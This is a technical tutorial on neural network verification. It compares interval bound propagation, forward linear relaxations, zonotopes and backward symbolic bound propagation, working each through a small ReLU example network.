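# Backward symbolic bounds for neural networks, compared with interval and forward linear bounds

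## What it means to bound a network's output

Neural network verification aims to prove statements about a trained network for every input in some region, not just the inputs someone has tested. One such statement is that no small change to a photograph's pixels can alter the label an image classifier gives it. Another is that a network advising pilots how to avoid a collision never recommends the wrong turn in a certain class of encounters. Many of these statements reduce to how low or how high one output of the network can go while the input stays inside the region. A limit on that output is called a bound, and verifiers, the programs that construct the proofs, depend heavily on computing good bounds.

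The bounding method that takes the least computation pushes an interval of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Other methods carry linear expressions instead of intervals, either forward from the input or backward from the output. The top-ranked verifiers in the field's annual contest now rely on linear expressions, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

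### The network and the region

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each hidden layer first takes weighted sums of the numbers coming from the layer before and adds a constant, the bias, to each sum. A map of this kind is affine. The layer then applies an activation function to every sum separately. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. If h is the vector of values leaving one layer, W the next layer's weights and d its biases, then the next layer computes

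z = W h + d, followed by h′ = ReLU(z).

The entries of z are the pre-activations, the values that enter the ReLUs. The output layer usually stops after the affine step.

For any given input, each ReLU is either on (it passes its pre-activation through) or off (it returns zero). For a fixed on/off pattern, the network is an affine function of its input. Maximizing an affine function over a box is easy, because each input can be set to its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and to its lower bound if its coefficient is negative. Verification is hard because the pattern can change as the input moves within the box.

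The input region in what follows is nearly always a box, in which each input varies within its own interval. For a network f with a single output and a box B, the problem is to find numbers L and U such that

L ≤ f(x) ≤ U for every x in B.

Bounds that meet this condition are sound, meaning that no input in the region violates them. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since any large enough U is sound. A tight bound is a sound bound close to the true minimum or maximum, and it is exact when some input attains it. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) measures the looseness of an upper bound as the gap between U and the true maximum of f over the box, and likewise measures the looseness of a lower bound as its gap from the true minimum.

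### How a lower bound proves a claim

Take a classifier of handwritten digits. It outputs ten scores, one per digit, and the highest score decides the label. Let x₀ be an image of a 3 that the network labels correctly, and let the region contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. The network is robust on this region if the score for 3 beats the other nine everywhere in it. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the condition as a positive smallest margin:

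min over i ≠ y of ( f_y(x) − f_i(x) ) > 0 for every x in the region,

where y is the correct label and f_i(x) the score for label i.

The score for 3 minus the score for a rival digit, say 8, is a linear function of the two outputs, so a verifier can fold the subtraction into the last layer's weights and treat the difference as the network's only output. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses this step for linear properties in general, so a theory of single-output networks also covers these properties in networks with several outputs. If the verifier computes a sound lower bound of 0.2 on the difference, no image in the region can score as high for 8 as it does for 3. The proof does not need the true minimum, which may be 0.9. Nine positive lower bounds, one for each rival, prove the claim for this image.

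If the lower bound had been −0.3, it would not have shown whether the network classifies every image in the region correctly. The network might misclassify one of them, or the bound might be loose. Tight bounds matter in practice because a loose bound, although it never proves a false claim, can leave true claims unproved.

### Why sampled inputs cannot do the same

Testing instead gives an upper limit on the minimum, since the difference at any image in the region is at least as large as the minimum over the region. If the difference is negative at any tested image, the claim is false. Even a million positive values would not prove the claim, because the difference could still be negative at an untested image.

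Adversarial attacks find more errors than random sampling because they follow the network's gradients towards inputs that it gets wrong. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured what a strong attack misses by comparing it with an exact method. On one digit classifier, with each pixel free to move by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack showed that 39.22% of test images had a wrongly labelled input somewhere in their region, while the exact share was 48.98%. On a network of the same architecture with changes of at most 0.1, the two figures were 4.11% and 4.38%, so the attack's shortfall was small there but serious for the larger region.

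Zhou and colleagues went further and trained 26 small networks, some with just ten numbers as input, to misclassify certain planted inputs but classify the inputs around them correctly. They then kept only the 206 counterexamples that a series of attacks failed to find, including one attack with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each. Because they selected for hidden counterexamples, the 206 are weak evidence of how often attacks fail on ordinary networks, and Tjeng and colleagues' figures are a better guide to that. They do show that a long and competent search can miss a counterexample that exists.

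A range estimated from samples has the same defect. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, evaluates a network at many well-spread points, improves the most extreme ones by optimization, and uses the resulting outputs to estimate the true range. A proof needs a range that encloses the true one, but this estimate lies inside it, so the tool's own description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

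### Complete and incomplete verifiers

The word "sound" applies to verifiers as well as to bounds. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and as complete if it produces one or the other in finite time for any network.

An incomplete verifier works with an enclosure of the outputs that the network can reach. If the enclosure lies entirely on the safe side, the claim holds. Otherwise, the verifier may have to return "unknown". A complete verifier reasons about the exact set of outputs, typically by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that a user can get more answers by waiting longer. Even a long time limit can leave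 claims undecided. Ladner and colleagues report a run of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, on 60,000 robustness claims about six image classifiers. With 1,000 seconds for each claim, 2,994 remained undecided, including 14.33% of the claims about the worst of the six networks.

Even when an algorithm is provably sound, the software that implements it can have bugs. Zhou and colleagues used planted counterexamples to expose false proofs from three established verifiers. For two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the cause was a bug in a shared library, which handled one kind of pooling layer correctly only when two of the layer's settings were equal. The library's developers have since fixed it. Many verification algorithms also assume real arithmetic, but computers run networks in finite precision, so a claim that holds by a very small margin in theory can fail on a computer. The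 bounds below assume real arithmetic.

### An example small enough to solve

Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, work through a network with three inputs and two hidden layers. It is small enough to solve by hand and still awkward enough to separate the bounding methods from one another. The inputs a, b and c each lie in [−1, 1], and all biases are zero. The first hidden layer is

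y₀ = ReLU(a + b), y₁ = ReLU(a − b), y₂ = ReLU(c).

The second layer has the pre-activations

s₀ = y₀ + y₁, s₁ = −y₀ + y₁ + y₂, s₂ = −y₀ + y₁ − y₂,

and the output is ReLU(s₀) + ReLU(s₁) + ReLU(s₂).

The exact range of each pre-activation over the box limits how many on/off patterns matter. A ReLU is always off if its pre-activation's upper bound is at most zero, and always on if the lower bound is at least zero. In either case the ReLU is stable, which means it is exactly linear over the box. If the bounds lie on both sides of zero, the ReLU is unstable and may be on for some inputs and off for others. With the exact ranges, the six ReLUs of the example divide as follows.

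| Pre-activation | Exact range over the box | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | [−2, 2] | unstable |
| a − b | [−2, 2] | unstable |
| c | [−1, 1] | unstable |
| s₀ = y₀ + y₁ | [0, 2] | stable, always on |
| s₁ = −y₀ + y₁ + y₂ | [−2, 3] | unstable |
| s₂ = −y₀ + y₁ − y₂ | [−3, 2] | unstable |

The upper end for s₀ is smaller than it would be if y₀ and y₁ could both equal 2 at once. Each can reach 2, but not together, because a + b and a − b add up to 2a, which never exceeds 2.

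In practice, a verifier classifies a ReLU as stable or unstable using the bounds it has computed for the hidden neurons, called intermediate bounds, because it does not have the exact ranges. If a loose method gave s₀ the range [−1, 4], the verifier would have to treat the ReLU as unstable, even though that ReLU never switches off.

We now find the largest possible output. The ReLU on s₀ always contributes y₀ + y₁, so the cases depend only on the signs of s₁ and s₂. Since y₂ is never negative, s₁ is never smaller than s₂. This means s₂ cannot be positive while s₁ is negative, which leaves three cases.

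- **Both s₁ and s₂ are at least zero.** The output is (y₀ + y₁) + (−y₀ + y₁ + y₂) + (−y₀ + y₁ − y₂), which simplifies to 3y₁ − y₀. Because y₁ is at most 2 and y₀ at least 0, this is at most 6.
- **Only s₁ is at least zero.** The output is (y₀ + y₁) + (−y₀ + y₁ + y₂) = 2y₁ + y₂, which is at most 4 + 1 = 5.
- **Both are negative.** The output is y₀ + y₁, at most 2.

So the output never exceeds 6. It reaches 6 at a = 1 and b = −1, where the first layer gives y₀ = 0 and y₁ = 2, and the output is 2 + (2 + y₂) + (2 − y₂) = 6 whatever the value of c. The exact maximum is therefore 6, and the exact minimum is 0, at a = b = c = 0. An upper bound of 7 would be sound with an error of 1, but an upper bound of 5.9 would be wrong because the output can reach 6.

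### Why the cases get out of hand

The calculation was short because a little algebra ruled out most of the cases. A program that tried every activation pattern of the five unstable ReLUs would have to check 2⁵ = 32 cases, and each additional unstable ReLU would double that number.

Real networks have many more ReLUs. One of the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues verified contains 4,804. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, all but about 121 of them were provably stable for an average test image, which still allows 2¹²¹ patterns, a number with 37 digits. That is the most a solver could have to check, because many patterns cannot occur and a good solver discards others in bulk. Theirs took 3.5 seconds per image on average. A network with the same architecture but a different training method had about 546 unstable ReLUs, and the average rose to 136 seconds. Part of the difference in time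 comes from how many rival labels the solver could rule out early. Ordering the cases cleverly is unlikely to remove the problem altogether, because verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) credits this result to the developers of the early solver Reluplex.

Verifiers therefore start with a method that takes less computation. In the usual practice, as Zelazny and colleagues describe it, the solver replaces each unstable ReLU with linear functions that enclose it, then computes output bounds from those functions without going through the cases. These bounds are sound but may be looser than the exact ones. Whether that matters depends on the claim being proved. In the example, where the exact maximum is 6, an upper bound of 7 is enough to prove that the output stays below 8 but not that it stays below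 6.5.

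## Bounds carried forward: intervals and linear relaxations

Interval bound propagation bounds the example's output without going through any cases. It computes an interval for each first-layer neuron from the intervals of a, b and c, uses those to compute the second layer's intervals, and continues to the output. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, according to *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018). On the example, the method gives an upper bound of 9, although the output never exceeds 6. Carrying linear functions of a, b and c through the layers instead of intervals lowers the bound to 8.

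### Interval bound propagation

The pre-activation s₁ = −y₀ + y₁ + y₂ has inputs y₀ and y₁ in [0, 2] and y₂ in [0, 1]. Its maximum is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, reached when y₁ and y₂ are at their upper bounds and y₀, which has a negative weight, is at its lower bound. Its minimum is −2 + 0 + 0 = −2, reached at the opposite bounds.

The same reasoning covers a whole layer. Let h be the vector entering the layer, with each entry between the matching entries of two vectors l and u. Write W⁺ for the matrix that keeps the positive weights in W and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻ for the matrix that keeps the negative weights. Then z = W h + d satisfies, entry by entry,

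W⁺ l + W⁻ u + d ≤ z ≤ W⁺ u + W⁻ l + d.

Gowal and colleagues use an equivalent form that needs two matrix multiplications instead of four. It describes each interval by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. The new centre is W μ + d and the new radius is |W| r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For s₁, the incoming centres are 1, 1 and 0.5, and so are the radii. The new centre is −1 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the radius is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the interval is again [−2, 3].

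The activation function is easier to bound because ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same holds for any other increasing activation function, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent.

| Pre-activation | Interval before the ReLU | Interval after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] |
| a − b | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] |
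| c | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| s₀ = y₀ + y₁ | [0, 4] | [0, 4] |
| s₁ = −y₀ + y₁ + y₂ | [−2, 3] | [0, 3] |
| s₂ = −y₀ + y₁ − y₂ | [−3, 2] | [0, 2] |

The output is the sum of the last three ReLUs, so it lies in [0, 9]. (Zelazny and colleagues print [−2, 4] and [−4, 2] for s₁ and s₂. Those must be misprints, since they would require y₂ to reach 2.)

Each step in the table is exact if its inputs can take every combination of values in their box. This is true in the first layer, because the input region is a box, but not in the second. The intervals for y₀ and y₁ allow every point in a square with sides of length 2, but the network can only produce points in the half where y₀ + y₁ ≤ 2. The upper bound for s₀ is 4, reached at the corner where both equal 2, but the true maximum is 2. This accounts for two of the three units by which 9 exceeds the right answer.

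The remaining unit comes from y₂. The final sum adds the maxima s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 2, although the first requires y₂ = 1 and the second requires y₂ = 0.

This weakness of interval arithmetic, usually called the dependency problem, long predates its use on neural networks. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with the function 2x − x for x in [0, 1]. The true range is [0, 1], but subtracting the interval [0, 1] from [0, 2] gives [−1, 2].

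They also work through a toy collision-avoidance network with two inputs, the distance x to an intruder, in [4, 6], and its angle of approach y, in [1, 5]. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, the other computes x + y, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. The neurons' intervals are [11, 27] and [5, 11], so the output interval is [0, 22], which is too wide to prove that the angle stays at or below 20. The network cannot actually output 22, because that would require x = 6 and y = 5 in the first neuron but x = 4 and y = 1 in the second.

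One remedy is to split the input region into smaller boxes. If the verifier splits the range of y at 3 and bounds each half separately, it gets [2, 16] and [6, 20], which is just enough for the proof. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs split, and even a small image has hundreds of inputs.

A verifier can avoid the dependency problem in the last affine layer with almost no extra computation. Computing a separate interval for each of two rival scores and subtracting one from the other ignores the fact that both scores are sums over the same hidden neurons. Gowal and colleagues show that folding the subtraction into the last layer's weights, as in the previous section, gives a bound at least as tight, because the two weights on each shared neuron can partly cancel before the interval bounds are applied.

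No such trick works for the hidden layers, because a ReLU separates each layer from the next. The intervals tend to widen with depth, and on deep networks they often become too wide to prove anything (Le, Duong et al., *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, 2026). Networks trained specifically to have tight interval bounds are an exception.

### Two lines around an unstable ReLU

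To improve on interval bounds, a method has to record how each neuron depends on the inputs. Linear expressions are convenient for this because a weighted sum of them is also linear. Stable ReLUs keep the expressions linear, since they are exactly linear themselves. An unstable ReLU is not linear, but one linear function can bound it from above and another from below. Such a pair is called a linear relaxation.

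Suppose the pre-activation z lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u. The graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). The straight line joining the two ends lies above the graph everywhere in between:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The line is exact at both ends and furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where its height is −ul/(u − l). On the other side, any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do:

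αz ≤ ReLU(z).

The line αz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative, so it is a valid lower bound on the ReLU. The slope α is a free choice that determines where the bound is loose. Setting α = 0 makes the line exact for negative z but up to u too low for positive z, while setting α = 1 makes it exact for positive z but up to −l too low for negative z. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) describes each of these lines as a tightest lower line, meaning that no other valid line lies above it over the whole interval. The shape of the ReLU alone therefore does not determine which slope to use.

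In the example, a + b lies in [−2, 2], so the upper line for y₀ is (a + b + 2)/2. The pre-activation c lies in [−1, 1], so the upper line for y₂ is (c + 1)/2. Both lines have slope ½ because both intervals are symmetric around zero. For s₁, which lies in [−2, 3], the upper line is 0.6(s₁ + 2).

### The triangle relaxation

These lines come from a slightly tighter relaxation. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, described an unstable ReLU with input z and output y by three constraints:

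y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together they allow a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, the smallest convex region that contains it. Its area is −lu/2. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) sums this area over a network's ReLUs and reduces the total during training to make the network easier to verify.

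For a pre-activation in [−2, 2], the triangle has an area of 2. The rectangle that interval propagation allows is 4 wide and 2 high, so its area is 8. A relaxation with the upper line and one lower line of slope α has an area of 4 for every α because the interval is symmetric. In general, the area depends on α.

The triangle is smaller because it has two lower edges, α = 0 and α = 1, and both apply at once. Ehlers passed the constraints for the whole network to a linear programming solver, which can use both edges. The methods below keep only one lower and one upper linear function per neuron, so they must choose a single lower line for each unstable ReLU. Their bounds are somewhat looser, but they don't need a solver.

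Either way, the verifier needs l and u before it can draw any lines, and loose values give a loose relaxation. If c were known only to lie in [−3, 3], the upper line for y₂ would be c/2 + 1.5. At c = 1 that line gives 2, whereas the line for [−1, 1] gives the correct value of 1. Ehlers took the first values of l and u from interval arithmetic, then used the solver to minimize and maximize each neuron's value under the constraints. This narrowed the ranges and shrank the triangles, and he noted that the process can be repeated. Most later methods also alternate between bounding a neuron and relaxing it.

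### Chords and tangents for curved activations

The same idea works for the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z), although neither has a corner. Both are S-shaped, bending upward to the left of zero and downward to the right. In the CROWN method, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), the choice of the two lines depends on the signs of l and u.

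If the interval lies to the right of zero, the chord between the curve's two ends lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. For tanh on [0, 1], the chord is about 0.76z, and the tangent at the midpoint is about 0.79z + 0.07. If the interval lies to the left of zero, the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it.

When an interval straddles zero, a suitable upper line starts at the curve's left end and touches the curve to the right of zero. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve to the left of zero. For tanh on [−1, 1], the points of contact are near 0.46 and −0.46, and the lines are approximately 0.82z + 0.06 and 0.82z − 0.06. The strip between the lines is narrow compared with the interval [−0.77, 0.77] that interval propagation would give. If a point of contact would fall outside [l, u], the chord replaces that line.

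### Carrying linear functions forward

Forward symbolic propagation uses a linear relaxation of every activation function to carry two linear functions of the input through the network for each neuron, a lower and an upper bound on its value. Wang and colleagues introduced an early form in 2018 in the verifier ReluVal.

Let x be the network's input and h(x) the vector entering some layer, with linear functions L(x) ≤ h(x) ≤ U(x). At the input itself, L and U are both equal to x. The affine part of the layer turns them into

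L′ = W⁺ L + W⁻ U + d and U′ = W⁺ U + W⁻ L + d.

This applies the interval rule to functions instead of numbers, so terms in the same input can cancel. In the toy collision-avoidance network, both hidden neurons are always positive, so they pass on 2x + 3y and x + y unchanged. The output is exactly x + 2y, which ranges over [6, 16], so the verifier proves that the angle stays at or below 20 without splitting anything.

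Before a ReLU, the verifier concretizes the two functions of each neuron. It takes l to be the smallest value of the lower function over the input box and u to be the largest value of the upper function. If l ≥ 0, both functions pass through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, both become zero. If the ReLU is unstable, the functions change as follows:

L becomes αL and U becomes u(U − l)/(u − l).

The new functions are sound because neither line slopes downward. Replacing a pre-activation with its upper function therefore cannot decrease the upper line's value, and replacing it with its lower function cannot increase the lower line's value.

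ReluVal did not use these lines. At an unstable ReLU it usually dropped both functions and continued with the numbers 0 and u. Even so, its developers found that symbolic intervals reduced the error in the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain intervals. They would not improve the bound in the running example, because all three first-layer ReLUs are unstable. Only numbers would reach the second layer, and the bound would again be 9.

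Within months, the same group closed this gap with a successor called Neurify, presented in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018). Neurify keeps linear functions as bounds both above and below an unstable ReLU. They report that it cut, on average, 59.64% more of the overestimation error than ReluVal's method did. Neurify gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line, u/(u − l). This minimizes the lower line's greatest distance from the ReLU, since the line falls short by the same amount at both ends of the interval. More recent accounts, such as *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues), leave the lower slope open, and many verifiers now tune it by optimization.

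### The example with linear functions

Setting every lower slope to zero keeps the arithmetic short. The functions up to the second layer's pre-activations are then as follows.

| Neuron | Lower function | Upper function | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | 0 | 0.5a + 0.5b + 1 | [0, 2] |
| y₁ | 0 | 0.5a − 0.5b + 1 | [0, 2] |
| y₂ | 0 | 0.5c + 0.5 | [0, 1] |
| s₀ | 0 | a + 2 | [0, 3] |
| s₁ | −0.5a − 0.5b − 1 | 0.5a − 0.5b + 0.5c + 1.5 | [−2, 3] |
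| s₂ | −0.5a − 0.5b − 0.5c − 1.5 | 0.5a − 0.5b + 1 | [−3, 2] |

The linear bounds improve on the intervals for s₀. When the verifier adds the upper functions of y₀ and y₁, the terms in b cancel and leave a + 2, so the upper bound is 3 instead of 4. The other two ranges were already exact.

Next come the three remaining ReLUs. The one on s₀ is always on, so its upper function stays a + 2. The one on s₁ has the range [−2, 3], so the verifier adds 2 to the upper function and multiplies by 3/5, which gives 0.3a − 0.3b + 0.3c + 2.1. For s₂, with the range [−3, 2], it adds 3 and multiplies by 2/5, which gives 0.2a − 0.2b + 1.6. The upper function of the output is the sum of all three:

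1.5a − 0.5b + 0.3c + 5.7.

Over the box, the upper function has a maximum of 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 5.7 = 8, at a = 1, b = −1 and c = 1. The lower function is zero, which is the exact minimum. The upper bound of 8 is 1 lower than the interval bound but still 2 above the true maximum.

The network's real output at that corner is 6, so the upper bound is too high by 2. Half of this gap comes from y₀. At a = 1 and b = −1, the input to its ReLU is 0, so y₀ is 0, but the ReLU's upper line has a height of 1 there. This error passes through s₀ to the output. The other half comes from s₂, which contains −y₂. The upper function for s₂ needs a lower bound on y₂ and uses 0, although y₂ is 1 when c = 1.

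The second error is typical of how forward propagation loses tightness. Where the ReLUs of s₁ and s₂ are both on, together they contribute −2y₀ + 2y₁ to the output, and y₂ cancels. But the verifier has already replaced y₂ with 0.5c + 0.5 in the upper function of s₁ and with 0 in the upper function of s₂. When it reaches the output, it has only functions of a, b and c. The information that both expressions replaced the same neuron is lost, so they cannot cancel.

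The verifier works layer by layer, building each layer's bounds only from the finished bounds of the layer before, so later steps cannot recover information those bounds left out. Interval propagation works the same way but keeps even less information, because its bounds are only numbers.

The lower slopes also affect which ReLUs the verifier can identify as stable. With Neurify's slope, the lower functions of y₀ and y₁ are 0.5a + 0.5b and 0.5a − 0.5b. They sum to a, so the lower bound on s₀ becomes −1 and the verifier would have to treat a ReLU that is always on as unstable. Plain intervals give the exact lower bound of 0, so the range from linear functions is not always inside the interval range. A verifier can compute both ranges and keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound.

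### Zonotopes

Another forward method keeps one linear expression for each neuron instead of two. The expression is a constant plus multiples of error terms, which are extra variables that represent the uncertainty and can each take any value in [−1, 1]. In the example, a, b and c already range over [−1, 1], so they can serve as the first three error terms. Several neurons can share an error term, which lets the method track which values occur together. The set of points that such expressions describe is called a zonotope.

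Affine layers are exact for zonotopes, as they only add and scale the expressions. An unstable ReLU again needs two lines, but now the lines must be parallel. The verifier writes the ReLU's output as

λz + μ + μe,

where e is a new error term. As e moves between −1 and 1, the output moves across a strip bounded by λz and λz + 2μ, and the strip is equally wide for every z.

In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues found the slope that minimizes the area of the parallelogram this strip covers over [l, u], and used it in a verifier called DeepZ. For slopes up to u/(u − l), the strip has to be wide enough to contain the point (u, u), so the area is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. For steeper slopes, the strip has to be wide enough to contain (l, 0), so the area is −λl(u − l), which grows with λ. The minimum is therefore at λ = u/(u − l), the slope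 of the line between the two ends of the graph. There, μ is −ul/(2(u − l)) and the area is −lu, twice that of the triangle.

Each unstable ReLU adds one error term and stable ones add none, so the expressions get longer as the input region grows and more ReLUs become unstable. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adds error terms in the same way and calls them generators.

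In the example, the first layer's outputs are

y₀ = 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5 + 0.5e₀,
y₁ = 0.5a − 0.5b + 0.5 + 0.5e₁,
y₂ = 0.5c + 0.25 + 0.25e₂.

Adding the first two gives s₀ = a + 1 + 0.5e₀ + 0.5e₁, with a range of [−1, 3]. The ranges of s₁ and s₂ are [−2.5, 3] and [−3, 2.5]. All three are looser on at least one side than the ranges in the previous table, because the lower lines now slope. The final upper bound is still better, at about 7.07 compared with 8. The lower bound is much worse, at about −2.05, even though a sum of ReLUs can never be negative.

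The upper bound improves further if the verifier also runs interval propagation and uses the tighter range for each hidden neuron. The ReLU on s₀ is then stable, the ranges of s₁ and s₂ are exact, and the same calculation gives 6.6. The output now adds s₀, 0.6s₁ and 0.4s₂, plus the widths of two strips. The weights of y₀ in these three terms are 1, −0.6 and −0.4, which sum to zero, and its contributions cancel because all three expressions contain the same e₀. The two-function method could not cancel them because it replaced y₀ by its upper function in s₀ and by zero in s₁ and s₂.

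A verifier that uses zonotopes still works layer by layer. It can't change the slope it chose for a ReLU after passing it, and the parallel lines that bound the ReLU can be a poor fit for later layers. Zonotopes preserve more of the relationships between neurons than intervals do, but their expressions grow with the number of unstable ReLUs.

There is less agreement about the best strip for curved activations. *RNN-Guard* (2023), which deals with recurrent networks, encloses tanh between two parallel lines with the slope of the chord. DeepZ instead uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u, and draws its lines through the two end points. On [0, 1], the strip is about 0.08 high with the chord's slope and about 0.34 with DeepZ's. But the narrower strip reaches 0.84 at z = 1, while tanh stays below 0.77 on this interval. DeepZ's strip has exactly the same range as the curve. Singh and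 colleagues required this and minimized the strip's area under that constraint. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls designing such enclosures an art and warns that it is hard to predict which ones will do well in practice.

DeepZ showed that zonotopes could handle fairly large networks. On a digit classifier with 88,500 hidden units, it proved 97% of the robustness claims for pixel changes of up to 0.1, averaging 133 seconds each. The network was trained with DiffAI, which optimizes provable bounds, so the result is not a good guide to how DeepZ performs on networks trained in the ordinary way. On a smaller classifier, Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with Fast-Lin, a verifier that also encloses each ReLU between parallel lines but works backward from the output. Both proved the same share of claims, and DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster.

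## How symbolic bounds are propagated backward

The forward methods lose information because they fix each neuron's bounds before reaching the layers that use that neuron. Back-substitution starts at the output, writing it as a linear expression in the last hidden layer's variables. It then replaces those variables with their bounds in terms of the previous layer, and repeats until only the inputs remain. On the running example, this lowers the upper bound from 8 to 6.6, using the same ranges for the hidden neurons and the same lines around each ReLU.

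### The example worked backward

The output is ReLU(s₀) + ReLU(s₁) + ReLU(s₂), and the ranges of the three pre-activations are [0, 3], [−2, 3] and [−3, 2]. The ReLU on s₀ is always on. The other two have the upper lines 0.6(s₁ + 2) and 0.4(s₂ + 3). Each ReLU has a coefficient of +1 in the output, so putting its upper line in its place can only raise the sum:

output ≤ s₀ + 0.6s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 2.4.

The pre-activations are exact sums of first-layer neurons, so the next step involves no approximation:

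(y₀ + y₁) + 0.6(−y₀ + y₁ + y₂) + 0.4(−y₀ + y₁ − y₂) + 2.4 = 2y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 2.4.

The neuron y₀ has dropped out, because its coefficients 1, −0.6 and −0.4 sum to zero, and most of y₂ has cancelled too. The upper lines for the remaining neurons are y₁ ≤ (a − b + 2)/2 and y₂ ≤ (c + 1)/2, which give

output ≤ a − b + 0.1c + 4.5.

Over the box, this has a maximum of 6.6, at a = 1, b = −1 and c = 1, the same value Zelazny and colleagues obtain. The forward calculation gave 8 because it replaced y₀ and y₂ separately inside s₀, s₁ and s₂ before combining the three expressions, whereas the backward calculation combines them first.

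This calculation used only upper lines because no coefficient was negative. If the expression had contained −0.4y₀, the verifier would have used the lower line for y₀, because an upper bound on −0.4y₀ requires a lower bound on y₀.

### The general recursion

Take a network with K hidden layers. Write h₀ for the input x, and for each hidden layer k let

z_k = W_k h_{k−1} + d_k and h_k = ReLU(z_k).

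The output is f = w h_K + d, where w is a row of weights and d a number.

Every ReLU is bounded above by a line pz + q and below by a line αz. For an unstable ReLU, p = u/(u − l) and q = −ul/(u − l), and the verifier sets the lower slope α. A ReLU that is always on has p = α = 1 and q = 0, and one that is always off has p = q = α = 0.

At each layer k, the verifier stores a row of coefficients g_k and a constant r_k such that f ≤ g_k h_k + r_k. It starts with g_K = w and r_K = d, which make the bound an equality. It then moves the bound back one layer at a time, using two steps for each layer.

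**Through the ReLUs.** The coefficient of neuron i changes from g_{k,i} to

v_{k,i} = p_{k,i} g_{k,i} if g_{k,i} ≥ 0, and v_{k,i} = α_{k,i} g_{k,i} if g_{k,i} < 0.

Each positive coefficient also adds g_{k,i} q_{k,i} to the constant.

**Through the affine map.** Substituting W_k h_{k−1} + d_k for z_k gives

g_{k−1} = v_k W_k and r_{k−1} = r_k + Σ g_{k,i} q_{k,i} + v_k d_k,

where the sum runs over the neurons with positive coefficients.

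After K rounds, the upper bound is f(x) ≤ g₀ x + r₀, which is linear in the input. For a lower bound, the verifier uses lower lines where coefficients are positive and upper lines where they are negative.

The relevant sign is that of the current coefficient, which combines the weights and slopes of all the later layers and may differ in sign from any single weight in the network. In the example, y₀ has weights of 1, −1 and −1 in the second layer, but its coefficient in the output bound is zero.

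To bound several outputs at once, the verifier stacks their rows into a matrix G_k. The recursion becomes

G_{k−1} = (G_k ⊙ S_k) W_k,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and S_k contains the chosen slopes. S_k needs a separate entry for every pair of output and neuron, since one output may have a positive coefficient on a neuron for which another output has a negative one. CROWN uses this recursion with the factors grouped slightly differently. It also covers the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, whose lower lines have constants of their own. Those constants enter r_k wherever the lower line does.

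The expression stays linear however deep the network is. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* also presents quadratic bounds on the activations, which can follow a curve more closely. However, the final step is then harder, because maximizing a general quadratic function over the region is a non-convex problem. To keep an upper bound easy to maximize, the method must use linear bounds above the activations and quadratic bounds only below them.

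### Turning the expression into a number

Concretization takes the worst case of g₀ x + r₀ over the input region. In a box, the sign of each coefficient determines which end of its range the input takes. If input j ranges over [x̲ⱼ, x̄ⱼ], the upper bound is

U = Σ_{g₀ⱼ>0} g₀ⱼ x̄ⱼ + Σ_{g₀ⱼ<0} g₀ⱼ x̲ⱼ + r₀.

For a box that extends ε from its centre x₀ along each coordinate, this simplifies to g₀ x₀ + r₀ + ε Σ |g₀ⱼ|.

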